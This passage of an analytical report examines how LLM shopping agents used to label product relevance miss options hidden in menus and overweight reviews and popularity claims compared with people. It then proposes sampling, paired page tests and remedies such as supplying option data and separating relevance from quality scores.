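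None of these tests includes the strongest models from autumn 2026. Those models will probably operate menus more reliably and may explore pages more thoroughly without being told to. They still can't read a colour that the software hasn't collected or a menu that the screenshot doesn't show.

### Shoppers can miss hidden content too

Besides missing product details, an agent can also find details that a customer wouldn't see, which is a problem if the aim is to imitate customers. A shopper who wants a green tumbler may see a pink one in the photo and leave without opening the colour menu. An agent with the complete page code may find the green option immediately, even though it isn't visible on the screen.

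Suppose 1,000 visitors want a green tumbler, 60% of them open the menu, and 10% of those who discover the green version buy it. The shop sells 60 tumblers. It then replaces the menu with coloured buttons that everyone notices, and sales rise to 100. Agents that find green and buy at the same rate as people would give quite different predictions:

| | Sales with a menu | Sales with visible buttons |
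|---|---|---|
| Real visitors | 60 | 100 |
| Agents with the complete page code | 100 | 100 |
| Agents that can't read the menu | 0 | 100 |

Tests using agents with the complete code would show no benefit from the redesign, because those agents never had difficulty finding the colour. Tests using agents that can't read menus would greatly exaggerate the benefit. To predict the real effect, agents would have to open the menu about as often as customers do. The 60% used here is invented, and a shop would need to replace it with its own figure, which will vary with the page's design, the device and how much the customer cares about colour.

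Giving an agent a page's complete code can also mislead it about the product. The code might contain a colour that has sold out, or text from a panel that the shop no longer displays. Liu and colleagues found that their filters for web pages sometimes let invisible elements through. On desktop computers, they found that accessibility trees could list controls that another part of the screen completely covered.

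The study defines full relevance by whether a product matches the query and the intent behind it, not by how easy the match is to discover. One could still defend the Etsy agent's label for the tumbler, because someone looking for green would probably prefer a visibly green result to one that requires opening a menu, which makes the tumbler a slightly worse search result. A shop that cares about both relevance and ease of discovery should score them separately. Otherwise, a low score could mean either that the search engine found the wrong product or that the seller's page hides the right one.

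### Choosing the right human reference

Whether an agent should see hidden content and which people the agent should be compared with depend on what the shop wants to find out.

| Question | Human reference | What the agent should receive |
|---|---|---|
| Does the product match the query? | Annotators who have checked every option | All of the product's current options |
| What will customers buy? | Purchases by customers who made the same search | The page as customers see it, with menus closed |
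| Can customers find the colour? | Recorded sessions that show who opened the menu | The page as customers see it, with menus closed |
| Will a redesign increase sales? | An A/B test of the two designs | Both designs as visitors see them |

For the first question, giving annotators permission to open the listing isn't enough. Handa and colleagues let their annotators visit the product's page but don't report how many did, or whether they opened the menus. Some of the roughly 103 disagreements between annotators may have arisen because one person found an option the other missed. A shop could avoid this by requiring annotators to record which option matches the query, such as "green, in the colour menu".

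To answer the other three questions, the shop needs people who are shopping normally. If it tells them to inspect every menu, they will find more than ordinary customers do, and an agent that matches them will lead the shop to overestimate how easily customers find the colour. The recordings must also include menu clicks and scrolling. Without these, the shop can't distinguish a customer who saw that green was available and decided against it from one who never knew.

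## Do agents rely on reviews more than people do?

The other failure in the Etsy study was the listing that an agent labelled only partially relevant to "freida mcfadden", a novelist's name. It was a $3.50 digital download with McFadden's name in its title and many of her book covers in its picture. In its summary, the agent called the listing "highly relevant" to the search, then raised doubts because there were no reviews to show how good the product was and the seller's generic name gave no assurance that the e-books were official.

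Handa and colleagues attribute the label to the agent relying too heavily on reviews. One case can't show that, because the agent gave two reasons and either could have lowered the label. The agent may also have been unsure what was for sale. Someone who wants the novels themselves would find an unofficial collection only a partial match, but someone who searches for an author on a marketplace for handmade goods may well want something book-themed.

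### What the prompt asks for

The agent had good reason to mention reviews because its prompt instructed it to consider them and to summarize both good and bad points. When a product matches the query perfectly, the lack of reviews may be the only bad point the agent can find, and that complaint can then influence the label.

The worked examples may have the same effect. The sample answer for "House of Staunton Chess Set" lists "only 3 total reviews providing limited social proof" as a drawback. The main problem it gives is the wrong brand, so the reviews may not be what lowers the label to somewhat relevant. But the only product with few reviews gets that middle label, and the only highly relevant product, the necklace, has 500 reviews. The snack example does show the model that reviews can't make up for a poor match, since the snack is labeled not relevant despite its seller's 1,470 reviews.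 However, no example shows that a good match doesn't need reviews.

The prompt also explains how to use reviews "when customer reviews are provided", but gives no advice for listings without any. A model could treat missing reviews as neutral or as a bad sign, and the chess example suggests the latter.

The model may have chosen this label because it gives reviews too much weight whatever it is asked, or because it followed instructions that mix relevance with trust and quality. The annotators' guidelines make the second explanation more plausible, because they mention neither reviews nor sellers. People and agents were therefore answering different questions, and some annotators might also have rated the download lower if given the agent's prompt. Running the model on the same listings with the annotators' guidelines as its prompt would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

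An Etsy agent's doubts about missing reviews make more sense when it is deciding what to buy, because a download from an unknown seller carries some risk and reviews are one of the few ways to judge it. But the purchase decision counts for only 10% of OptAgent's score, so these doubts distort the score mainly through the relevance label.

### How much more reviews are worth to an agent

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, measured how shopping agents respond to reviews. They built a mock shop called ACES, which shows eight products in two rows of four. The agent receives a screenshot and a request to choose a good product for a typical person. It can't open product pages, so it has to decide from the screenshot. The products came from Amazon and covered eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines.

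The researchers generated 500 versions of the page for each category. They shuffled the products, added tags such as "Sponsored" at random, and varied each product's price, rating and number of reviews. They multiplied the real number of reviews by a random factor, which fell between about 0.14 and 7 in 95% of cases. Because these changes were random, the effect of the reviews can be separated from the product's quality. In ordinary sales data, a product with many reviews may sell well because it is good.

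The researchers then fitted a conditional logit, a standard model of choice. It gives each product a score based on its price, rating, reviews, position and tags, and the chance that the agent chooses a product is proportional to the exponential of its score. Reviews add β × ln(number of reviews) to this score, where β is estimated from the agent's choices. Doubling the number of reviews therefore multiplies the odds of choosing the product by 2^β.

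For Claude Sonnet 4, β is 0.415, so if it would choose a product 10% of the time, doubling the number of reviews would raise that to 12.9%. A 10% chance equals odds of 0.10 / 0.90 = 0.111. Doubling the reviews multiplies the odds by 2^0.415 = 1.33, which gives odds of 0.148, or a chance of 0.148 / 1.148 = 12.9%.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient on log number of reviews | 0.415 | 0.739 | 0.501 |
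| Chance of choosing the product after its reviews double (10% before) | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| Chance after its rating rises by 0.1 stars (10% before) | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Price rise that would cancel out the doubling | 19% | 37% | 17% |

All three models favour products with more reviews, but they respond more to the star rating. An extra tenth of a star has about the same effect as tripling the number of reviews.

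Raw coefficients are a poor way to compare models. In *PriceBench*, a study of language models that book hotels, Kireyev (2026) explains that a model that chooses more consistently gets larger coefficients for everything, whatever it prefers. Dividing one coefficient by another removes this effect. Gemini has a larger review coefficient than Claude, but it is also more sensitive to price, so a doubling of reviews offsets a slightly smaller price rise for Gemini than it does for Claude. GPT-4.1 gives reviews the most weight with or without this adjustment.

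Agents that respond strongly to ratings on average can still ignore them when nothing else distinguishes the products. In another test, Allouah and colleagues showed agents eight products that were identical except that one was rated 0.1 stars higher. Claude Sonnet 4 chose a lower-rated product 28.7% of the time and GPT-4.1 15.1% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash always chose the higher-rated one. Some of the explanations treated the products as the same, and others dismissed the difference as insignificant or a display error.

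#### Why the result doesn't cover products without reviews

The formula can't describe a product with no reviews, such as the author-name download. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so such a product would have no chance of being chosen, however well it suited the customer. This is a consequence of the formula, not evidence of how agents behave. Multiplying actual review counts by a random factor doesn't produce listings without reviews either.

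Replacing ln(n) with ln(1 + n) would avoid the infinity, but the model would then give a product's first review the same effect as an increase from one review to three. A separate term for products without reviews, estimated from pages that include such products, would be better. The rating would need similar treatment, because a product without reviews usually has no rating either. An agent that avoids such a product may be reacting to the missing rating, the zero review count, or both.

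ACES has no human participants, so it can't show whether people respond less to reviews than agents do. Allouah and colleagues note that the agents' sensitivity to price is broadly similar to published estimates for human shoppers, but they make no such comparison for reviews. They reasonably argue that the models differ too much from one another for all of them to match people, but one of the models could still be close to human behavior.

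### Comparing people and agents on star ratings

Cherep and colleagues tested people as well as agents. In their framework, ABxLab, an agent has two product pages open in separate tabs and adds the product it judges better to the cart. They tested 17 models on 50 pairs of products, and recruited 30 people who each made 50 choices between the same products in a simpler interface. Ratings within a pair differed by at most 10 points out of 100, or half a star, and the more expensive product cost at most 50% more than the other.

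The table shows how much a higher rating and a lower price each changed the chance of choosing a product, in percentage points, for nine of the models and for people. A dagger marks effects that were not statistically significant.

| Who chose | Higher rating | Lower price |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 81.2 | 12.4† |
| o3 | 77.6 | 15.2 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.8 | 33.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 32.5 |
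| GPT-4o | 33.8 | 31.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 20.6 | 34.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.8† | 9.0† |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 2.9† | −0.9† |
| People | 5.0† | 9.4† |

For 14 of the 17 models, a higher rating raised the chance that the model chose a product by more than 30 percentage points. If two products are otherwise evenly matched, a gap of 81 points means the model chooses the higher-rated one about 90 times out of 100, while a gap of 5 points means it does so 52 or 53 times. The two models that barely responded to ratings strongly preferred the first or second product they viewed, so they weren't weighing the evidence as people do either.

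The human estimate is imprecise. The effect of price on people was 9.4 points but not statistically significant, so its margin of error must have been at least that large. If the margin for ratings was similar, the true human response could be zero or around 14 points. Even 14 points would be less than half of most models' response.

A bigger concern is that the participants may not have cared much which product they chose. They were paid to choose between products they weren't going to receive, and someone who clicks quickly to finish will respond weakly to everything. Real shoppers may pay more attention to ratings. Cherep and colleagues cite a field experiment at the furniture retailer Wayfair in which an extra half star raised sales by about 5%. If a product started with half of all choices, a 5% increase would take it to 52.5%, which matches the participants' response. This is only a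 rough check, because Wayfair shoppers have more than two options and can leave without buying, but it gives no sign that the participants were unusually indifferent to ratings.

The agents also treated small rating differences much like large ones. When the researchers varied the gap between two products' ratings, a bigger gap did little to strengthen the preference for the higher-rated product. The researchers interpret this as a simple rule of choosing the higher rating and considering price if the ratings are equal. The price results fit this rule, as Llama 4 Maverick's preference for the cheaper product rose from 30.2 to 93.2 points once both products had the same rating. A person might reasonably see 4.6 and 4.7 stars as equivalent and choose by price or looks. The agents couldn't choose by looks because they read page code without pictures.

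ABxLab doesn't test either situation in which the Etsy agents failed, because Cherep and colleagues removed products without ratings and products with several options. Their experiment also varied star ratings, not the number of reviews. It supports the suspicion that agents overreact to other customers' opinions, but an agent that follows ratings closely won't necessarily penalise a product without ratings.

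#### Hotels and unfamiliar sellers

The hotel study also suggests that agents rely on reviews more than people do. Kireyev had 28 models choose between real New York hotels with varying prices and review scores. Among the 20 models with reliable estimates, choices implied that an extra point on a ten-point review scale was worth between $68 and $1,071 for a room at $250 a night. Kireyev reports that the models that engaged with the task valued quality above the range documented for people. This gap is less certain than one measured by testing people and models in the same experiment, because the human figures come from separate studies of travellers and the models' dollar amounts shifted when Kireyev changed the task's format.

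These results also give little reason to expect that newer models will weigh reviews as people do. More capable models chose more consistently, but capability didn't predict whether they favoured price or quality. Models from the same family could differ widely. The extra point offset a price increase of $107 in GPT-5.4's choices, $222 in GPT-5.4 Mini's and $500 in GPT-5.4 Nano's. A shop that switches to a smaller model to save money could therefore change how heavily its simulated shoppers weigh reviews.

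Ratings may be a sensible guide when the seller is unfamiliar. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) asked mostly small models to choose between Amazon sellers offering the same product (*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*). The models gave more weight to seller ratings and prices than Amazon's algorithm for picking the default seller did. The algorithm heavily favoured products that Amazon sold or shipped. In an earlier study, people's choices differed from the algorithm's in a broadly similar way. This gives some support to the Etsy agent's caution about an unknown seller, at least as a way of deciding what to buy.

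GPT-4.1 nano tended to choose highly rated sellers in this study, but in ABxLab it ignored ratings and almost always chose the first product. A model's reliance on ratings in one test may therefore not carry over to a shop that presents the information differently.

### Do claims of popularity have the same effect?

Reviews tell an agent that other people have bought a product, and a line such as "our best-selling model" does the same. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured what such claims are worth to an agent. They showed a model two nearly identical products with the same rating and number of ratings, and added a sentence to one of them. They then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. For GPT-4o choosing headphones, the sentences were worth the following:

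| Sentence added | Price rise it offsets |
|---|---|
| "A popular choice." | 0.7% |
| "Chosen by over 1,000 customers." | 1.3% |
| A remark about a printed serial number | 2.0% |
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 12.9% |
| "The #1 best-selling model, chosen by over 100,000 customers." | 21.4% |

The two weaker claims had no more effect than the remark about a serial number. This may be reasonable, because both products in the example prompt that Buecheler and colleagues print already have 4,400 ratings, so the reader can tell that each has had more than 1,000 customers. A claim of 10,000 adds new information. The stronger sentences also call the product a best-seller, so the number of customers may not explain the whole jump.

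The experiment also shows why a large shift in choices can be misleading. With equal prices, GPT-4o chose the product with the 10,000-customer claim in all 144 trials, but it chose the one with the serial-number remark almost as reliably. When two products are otherwise identical, even a trivial difference can decide nearly every choice. Raising the price by a few per cent undid the effect of the serial number, but not that of the customer claim.

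Part of the 81-point response in ABxLab could have a similar cause, since the products in each pair were fairly similar. That can't fully explain it, though, because many pairs differed in price and the agents still tended to follow the rating.

Models differed here too. The 10,000-customer claim offset a price rise of 13.4% for Llama 3.3 70B but only 1.8% for Claude Sonnet. These figures depend on each model's sensitivity to price as well as to the claim. Nova Micro, a small Amazon model, kept choosing the product with the claim at more than twice the price. That result mostly reflects indifference to price, since the model often chose the more expensive of two identical products even without a claim.

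#### When popularity competes with relevance

In the studies so far, agents choose which product to buy, and popularity is a legitimate consideration in that choice. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, March 2026) comes closer to testing relevance. In its shopping test, a model chooses from about five products. One meets every requirement in the customer's query, and the others each miss one, such as the preferred brand. The researchers then add an invented claim that one of the weaker products sold more than 10,000 units in the past month. This claim doesn't change which product fits the query best.

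| Model | Correct without the claim | Correct with the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.5% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.0% | 55.5% |
| GPT-4o | 86.0% | 66.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.5% | 71.0% |

Accuracy fell by at least 18 points in all four models, including Gemini 3 Pro, the newest. Such a consistent drop is hard to attribute to chance, though the size of Gemini 3 Pro's drop is uncertain because its accuracy without any added claim ranged from 72% to 94% across parts of the shopping test.

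This is the best evidence here that models give popularity too much weight even when the customer has said what they want. It makes the first explanation of the author-name case more plausible but doesn't rule out the second. The effect probably depends on the choice being close. In a hiring version of the test, which used other kinds of misleading claims, GPT-4o was often swayed when the weaker candidates missed one requirement, but was at least 98% accurate when they missed two. Telling fully relevant products from partially relevant ones is a similarly close call, so reviews may affect that judgment more than they affect the judgment that a product is plainly irrelevant.

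The test has no human participants, and people might be swayed by the claim too. It also adds popularity to a poor match, while the Etsy agent penalised a good match for lacking popularity, and an agent could do one without the other.

### What should a missing review count for?

Whether an agent relies on reviews too much can also be judged against a calculation. A few reviews are weak evidence, so it makes sense to combine them with what is already known about similar products. A prior average does this by treating the category's average rating as if it were a certain number of extra reviews:

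estimate = (*k* × *m* + *n* × *r*) / (*k* + *n*)

Here *m* is the average rating in the category, *k* is the number of reviews that average counts for, *n* is the number of reviews the product has, and *r* is their average. Suppose *m* is 4.4 stars and *k* is 10. A product with three five-star reviews then gets (44 + 15) / 13 = 4.54.

The value of *k* depends on how much products differ. Ten is about right if products' true average ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3 stars and individual ratings of the same product have a standard deviation of 0.95 stars, because 0.95² / 0.3² is about 10. If we also assume a normal distribution, we can estimate the risk that a product's true average is below 4 stars.

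| Reviews | Their average | Estimate | Chance that the true average is below 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 4.40 | 9% |
| 3 | 5.0 | 4.54 | 2% |
| 500 | 4.6 | 4.60 | under 0.1% |
| 500 | 4.2 | 4.20 | under 0.1% |

The product without reviews gets the category's average, which puts it ahead of the one with 500 reviews and 4.2 stars. Under these assumptions, an agent that treats missing reviews as evidence of poor quality is making a mistake. A cautious buyer could still reasonably choose the 4.2-star product, because it is almost certainly decent and the unreviewed one has a 9% chance of being poor. Caution matters more for a washing machine than for a $3.50 download.

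The calculation also suggests that agents might misuse large review counts. In the ACES formula, going from 500 reviews to 1,000 helps a product as much as going from 5 to 10. With a prior average and a rating of 4.6, the smaller increase raises the estimate by 0.033 stars and the larger one by only 0.002. If the rating is 4.2, below the category's average, extra reviews should lower the estimate because they add evidence that the product is worse than most. The ACES formula has no term for this effect, so it can't show whether agents account for it. Testing that would require separate estimates for products with good and bad ratings.

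People may not follow this calculation either. The human evidence here concerns star ratings, and none of these experiments measured how people respond to the number of reviews or to a missing review count. If an agent departed from the prior average in the same way shoppers do, it would judge quality less accurately but predict sales better. A shop that wants to forecast purchases would need an agent as reluctant as its own customers to buy unreviewed products, even if that reluctance is excessive.

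A product with no reviews may also be too new to have collected any, or it may have been on sale for three years without finding buyers. The second case suggests lower quality, so it deserves a lower starting estimate than the category's average. The Etsy agents didn't receive the listing date, so they had no reliable way to tell the two cases apart.

The estimate of quality shouldn't affect a relevance label. The author-name download matches the query equally well whether it has no reviews or 500. Reviews can still help with judging relevance when they contain facts about the product, such as a customer's remark that a "green" tumbler turned out to be blue.

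## How can the two failures be detected and reduced?

Handa and colleagues found the green tumbler and the author-name download by reading individual cases, and they didn't test a remedy for either failure. To learn how common the failures are, a shop can start with a labelled sample that deliberately includes the risky products. It can then run experiments on edited pages to find out what causes the low labels.

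### A sample that includes the risky products

A random sample contains few of the products that matter here. Suppose that in 5% of query-product pairs, the attribute that decides the match appears only in a menu. A sample of 287 pairs, the size used in the Etsy study, would contain about 14 such pairs. If the differences between the agent's scores and people's have a standard deviation of 0.6, the mean signed difference for those 14 would have a margin of error of about 0.31, nearly a third of a step.

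The shop can find more such pairs in its own database by taking queries that name a colour or size and looking for listings where that word appears in the options menu but not in the title or description. Someone should also check the photos, since a picture of a green tumbler shows the colour too. The shop can then divide both these listings and ordinary ones by number of reviews (none, 1 to 10, and 100 or more), which makes six groups. With 60 pairs in each group, the margin of error falls to 0.09 for the 180 menu-only pairs and 0.11 for the 120 pairs without reviews.

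The annotators have to open every menu, or they will make the same mistake as the agent. For each group, the shop should report how well the agent agrees with people, how well people agree with one another, and the mean signed difference, which shows whether the agent scores the group lower than people do.

The failures are more common in this sample than in ordinary searches, so an overall figure has to weight each group by its share of real searches. If the mean signed difference is −0.40 for menu-only pairs and −0.05 for the rest, and menu-only pairs make up 5% of searches, the overall figure is 0.05 × (−0.40) + 0.95 × (−0.05), or about −0.07. Without the weights, a sample that was half menu-only would give about −0.23.

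The groups also differ in ways unrelated to menus or reviews. For instance, listings without reviews tend to be newer and may have worse photos or vaguer titles, so the missing reviews may not be the cause of that group's low labels.

### Changing one thing on the page

A paired page test removes this problem by showing the agent two versions of the same listing. For the menu failure, one version has "green" in the title and the other has it only in the dropdown. The product comes in green either way, so the label should stay the same.

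The test is more informative with a third version, in which the tumbler doesn't come in green at all. An agent that labels all three versions fully relevant is ignoring colour. If an agent gives the second and third versions the same low label, the menu's contents either never reached the model or had no effect on it. The Etsy agents would receive identical input for those two versions, because their software doesn't extract the options.

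To test the effect of reviews, the shop shows the same listing with 0, 3 and 500 reviews. The last two versions should have the same average rating and review texts, so that only the count differs. The version with 0 reviews has no rating or texts. Another version could omit both the review section and the count, to separate a reaction to "0 reviews" from a reaction to having no information.

The author-name download needs one more comparison, because the agent also complained about the seller's generic name. The shop could test a generic and a well-known seller name, each with and without reviews. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the name may matter. The study showed 12 models pairs of products that met the same requirements, then swapped the names of the websites the products came from. In the shopping test, models were 19 to 65 percentage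 points more likely to choose a product under a favoured website's name. The test used names such as Amazon and eBay rather than those of small sellers on one marketplace, so the effect on Etsy could be much smaller.

#### The flip rate

The flip rate is the share of listings whose label changes between the two versions. Some labels would change anyway, because of the randomness in the model's answers. The shop therefore also needs to run one version twice. It should count falls and rises separately too, since random changes go both ways:

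flip rate = (falls + rises) / *n*

net fall = (falls − rises) / *n*

If every change is one step, the standard error of the net fall is √((flip rate − net fall²) / *n*). Here are invented results for 200 listings:

| Change to the page | Label falls | Label rises | Flip rate | Net fall (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (same page twice) | 9 | 11 | 10% | −1% (−5% to 3%) |
| "Green" moved from title to menu | 62 | 4 | 33% | 29% (22% to 36%) |
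| 500 reviews cut to 3 | 16 | 12 | 14% | 2% (−3% to 7%) |
| 500 reviews cut to 0 | 34 | 8 | 21% | 13% (7% to 19%) |

For the colour test, the net fall is 58 / 200 = 0.29 and its standard error is √((0.33 − 0.29²) / 200) = 0.035. The margin of error is 1.96 standard errors, or about 7 percentage points. The fall is much larger than this, so moving the colour into the menu clearly lowers the label.

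The flip rates alone don't show the effect of reviews clearly. Cutting 500 reviews to 0 changes 21% of labels, but about half as many change when the page stays the same, so the net fall of 13% is a better estimate of the damage. Cutting 500 reviews to 3 has no clear effect. This agent therefore seems to react to having no reviews at all, and a shop would look for a remedy aimed at new listings.

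#### Details that can spoil the test

Adding "green" to a title also makes it longer. Buecheler and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by comparing some of their sales claims with a neutral sentence of the same length. They also compared two neutral sentences with each other, which should show no effect. In the colour test, the title without "green" could contain a neutral word instead.

Adding listings helps more than repeating runs on the same listings. Buecheler and colleagues ran each comparison 24 times at each price, but used only six pairs of products per category. They resampled whole pairs to calculate their confidence intervals, but warn that with only six pairs the intervals may still be too narrow. A shop whose 200 listings come from 40 queries should likewise resample whole queries.

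A flip rate can also hide how strong an effect is, as choice rates at equal prices did in the study by Buecheler and colleagues. For example, a slight doubt and a serious one can both lower a relevance label by one step. Asking for a score from 0 to 100 alongside the label would help distinguish them. For purchase decisions, the shop can apply that study's price test to the well-reviewed product, showing the products in both orders because agents often favour one position.

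All this is cheap once someone has prepared the pages. For 200 listings, the six versions described for colour and review counts, plus one repeat, require 1,400 labels. At the Etsy study's prices, running all five agents would cost about $9.

### Why averaging more runs doesn't help

Running more agents is the easiest response to an unreliable score, but it cures neither failure. Suppose several agents' errors vary equally and any two agents' errors have a correlation of ρ. Averaging *m* agents leaves this share of one agent's error variance:

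1/*m* + (1 − 1/*m*) × ρ

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) derives this formula for panels of language models. With five agents and a correlation of 0.8, the formula gives 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.84, so 84% of the variance remains. Even an unlimited number of agents would leave 80%. The correlation of 0.8 is an assumption, because Handa and colleagues don't report how strongly their agents' errors correlate, though they could calculate it from their data.

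The average squared error is the square of the mean error plus the variance, and averaging agents with the same mean error reduces only the variance. Suppose an agent labels listings that don't mention green 0.35 of a step too low on average, and its errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. Its average squared error is 0.35² + 0.25 = 0.37. Averaging five such agents lowers the variance to 0.21 and the average squared error to 0.35² + 0.21 = 0.33, but the labels are still 0.35 of a step too low on average.

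Using different models helps less than their number suggests, because their errors are correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. A panel of *k* models with average correlation ρ is worth *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) independent votes, so the nine models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2. By the same formula, five agents with a correlation of 0.8 are worth only 1.2.

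Agreement among the models was also a poor guarantee of accuracy. When all nine gave the same answer, they were right 91% of the time, and on 51 of the 1,000 items all nine were wrong. More sophisticated ways to combine the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. The nine models had all the text they needed. The five Etsy agents were copies of one model and all lacked the tumbler's colours, so they were even more likely to make the same mistake.

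It is better to give the colour options to all five agents than to only one, even if the shop wants to vary the agents' inputs instead of their temperatures. If only one agent receives the options, its correct label of 1 and the others' labels of 0 average just 0.2.

### Getting the missing information to the agent

Experiments on other tasks give some support for supplying missing information and for combining page text with screenshots. The suggestions to open every control and to allow "not stated" as an answer are based only on the diagnosis of the two failures.

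#### Supplying the options as data

The shop already stores each product's colours and sizes, so its software can add them to the fields the model receives. The model then doesn't need to operate a menu to see them. A list of 30 options might take 150 tokens, which would add about 3% to the cost of each Etsy label.

In a similar test, Song and colleagues gave five models pairs of equally suitable products, one from a website the model favoured and one from a website it avoided. The customer had asked for a price within a limit, but neither product's text included a price. The models chose the favoured website's product 69% to 96% of the time. Adding the same acceptable price to both products lowered this rate by 3 to 28 percentage points. The drop was smallest for Qwen3.5-27B, which still chose the favoured website's product about 94% of the time.

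Adding information therefore helps when a model has been guessing at missing details, but it doesn't correct the model's other preferences. Allouah and colleagues found the same limit when they replaced their shop's screenshots with a clean list of product data, because a product's position in the list still strongly affected whether it was chosen. For Claude Sonnet 4, the odds of choosing an otherwise identical product were about 7.5 times as high when it was listed first as when it was listed last.

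Option lists can cause false matches. A green option might be sold out or available only in another size, or "green" might describe the engraving and not the tumbler. The shop should give the agent the combinations currently available, with a clear name for each option, and its paired tests should include some listings where "green" is misleading.

#### Opening every control first

When the shop can't access the data, as when it studies a competitor's site, software can open the controls before the model judges the product. Several 2026 systems explore pages this way for other purposes. *WebChallenger* (2026) describes a procedure for a general web agent in which software clicks an element and checks whether the address has changed. If it hasn't, the software records anything newly visible as the contents of a dropdown. *AutoSurfer* (2026) does much the same with nested menus to create training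 tasks for web agents.

*Framework and Benchmark for Code-Driven Agentic Testing in Web Development* (2026) includes an agent that looks for bugs and gives its verdict only after exploring the application. It receives a screenshot after each action and can also request the accessibility tree, partly to find content that screenshots don't show. Relevance agents could also explore before giving a verdict. Some tasks in *WebRetriever* (2026) could help check whether an agent explores well enough. For example, to list vaccination sites in Washington, the agent has to click "Show more" and then open the section on COVID-19.

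Having the model open the controls would be slow. In tests by Guan and colleagues, the fastest agent took 3.7 times as long as people, or roughly 18 seconds per task. At that speed, opening three menus on each of 60 products would take about 54 minutes. An ordinary program could do it much faster, and all five agents could share one saved copy of the results.

Clicking can also change the page. Choosing a colour may alter the price, and clicking the wrong button might put the product in the cart. *WebChallenger* skips login links, links to other sites and print buttons, and a shopping version would also need to skip purchase buttons. *WebChallenger* also limits how many elements it explores on each page. On a crowded product page, such a limit could stop the program before it reaches the colour menu.

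#### Combining text with screenshots

Guan and colleagues found 123 tasks that agents usually completed when given both a screenshot and an accessibility tree, which describes the page in text, but usually failed with the screenshot alone. Another 52 tasks were usually completed with the screenshot alone but usually failed with both. Giving agents both is therefore a sensible default, but it doesn't guarantee better results on every page.

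The extra input costs more and can contain contradictions, such as a pink tumbler in the photo and "green" in the menu. It also doesn't show what is in a closed custom menu, so the software still has to open it.

#### Allowing "not stated"

An agent should be able to answer "not stated" when it can't find the colour. How useful that answer is depends on what the shop does with it. Suppose a search for a green tumbler returns 100 tumblers, of which 60 have "green" in the title, 14 list green only in the menu, and 26 don't come in green. An agent that isn't given the menus answers "not stated" for the 40 without "green" in the title.

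| What the shop does with "not stated" | Share it reports as fully relevant |
|---|---|
| Counts it as partially relevant | 60% |
| Leaves those products out | 100% |
| Looks up the 40 missing colours | 74% (correct) |

Leaving the products out is worse than the original mistake. The lookup gives the right answer and needs to cover only 40 products instead of 100. The main risk is that the model will also answer "not stated" when a judgement is difficult. The shop can check for this by counting how often the agent answers "not stated" when the colour is in the title.

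### Keeping reviews out of the relevance label

The simplest remedy for the review failure is to withhold reviews while the model judges relevance. For the Etsy agents, that means removing the ratings and reviews from the input, along with the instruction to consider them and the worked example that criticises a chess set for having only three reviews. If the shop removes these one at a time and repeats the paired test after each removal, it will also learn which one caused the problem.

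Song and colleagues used this approach with their own relevance judge, removing website addresses and shop names before a model checked whether each item met the customer's requirements. The model's agreement with people, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.65 to 0.75 across three kinds of search, compared with 0.67 to 0.72 between people. A judge can evidently do well without a cue that might mislead it, though they don't report how it would have done with the names left in.

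Withholding reviews also removes any facts they contain about the product, such as its true colour. The shop could have another model extract these facts and pass them on without the rating or the number of reviews, but this extra step could introduce errors.

Removing the review fields would not remove all information about popularity, because sellers can also put sales claims in product titles. Such claims misled every model in the shopping test by Tang and colleagues.

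#### Separate scores

Reviews are still useful for judging quality and deciding what to buy, so the agent could give three scores: how well the product matches the query, how good it probably is, and how willing the customer would be to buy it. The author-name download could then be rated fully relevant, of unknown quality and slightly risky to buy. This remedy follows from the diagnosis, but the studies discussed here don't test it.

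Asking for all three scores in one answer costs little, but doubts about quality might still lower the relevance score. Asking about relevance separately, before giving the model the reviews, is safer. Making three calls per product would raise the cost of judging one page of results from about 40 cents to at most about $1.20.

Each score also needs its own human data. The shop can't use the existing relevance labels to check whether the quality scores are right or whether customers would buy the product. And if it wants a single number, it has to decide how much each score should count.

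#### Training on balanced examples

A shop that trains its own model can try to remove the association between reviews and relevance. Song and colleagues tested this approach with website names instead of reviews. They trained three small models on 5,000 pairs of products to prefer the one that better met the customer's requirements. Before training, the models chose Amazon's product over an equally suitable one from another website 54% to 63% of the time. When Amazon had the better product in half of the training pairs, this fell to between 50% and 52% after training.

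When Amazon had the better product in 80% of the training pairs, the models chose Amazon's product about 80% of the time even when the two products were equally suitable. If the products that a shop's annotators label relevant also tend to have more reviews, a model trained on those labels could easily learn to use the review count as a similar shortcut. Balanced training would require enough good matches without reviews, which may be hard to find for some kinds of product.

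### How far instructions help

Telling the model not to hold missing reviews against a product would be much easier, but the evidence on such instructions is mixed. Allouah and colleagues told agents not to be influenced by a product's position, but the top row kept most of its advantage. For Claude Sonnet 4, being in the top row rather than the bottom row multiplied a product's odds of being chosen by 3.5 without the instruction and by 2.8 with it. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 2.9 and 2.7.

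The same instruction had a side effect that matters here. It also told agents what they should consider, and the list included ratings and the number of reviews. The weight of reviews rose in all three models. The table converts the published estimates into the price rise that would cancel out a doubling of a product's reviews:

| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
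| None | 19% | 39% | 19% |
| Ignore position and consider price, reviews and other listed features | 26% | 45% | 24% |
| The same, plus "The user is price sensitive" | 3% | 4% | 2% |

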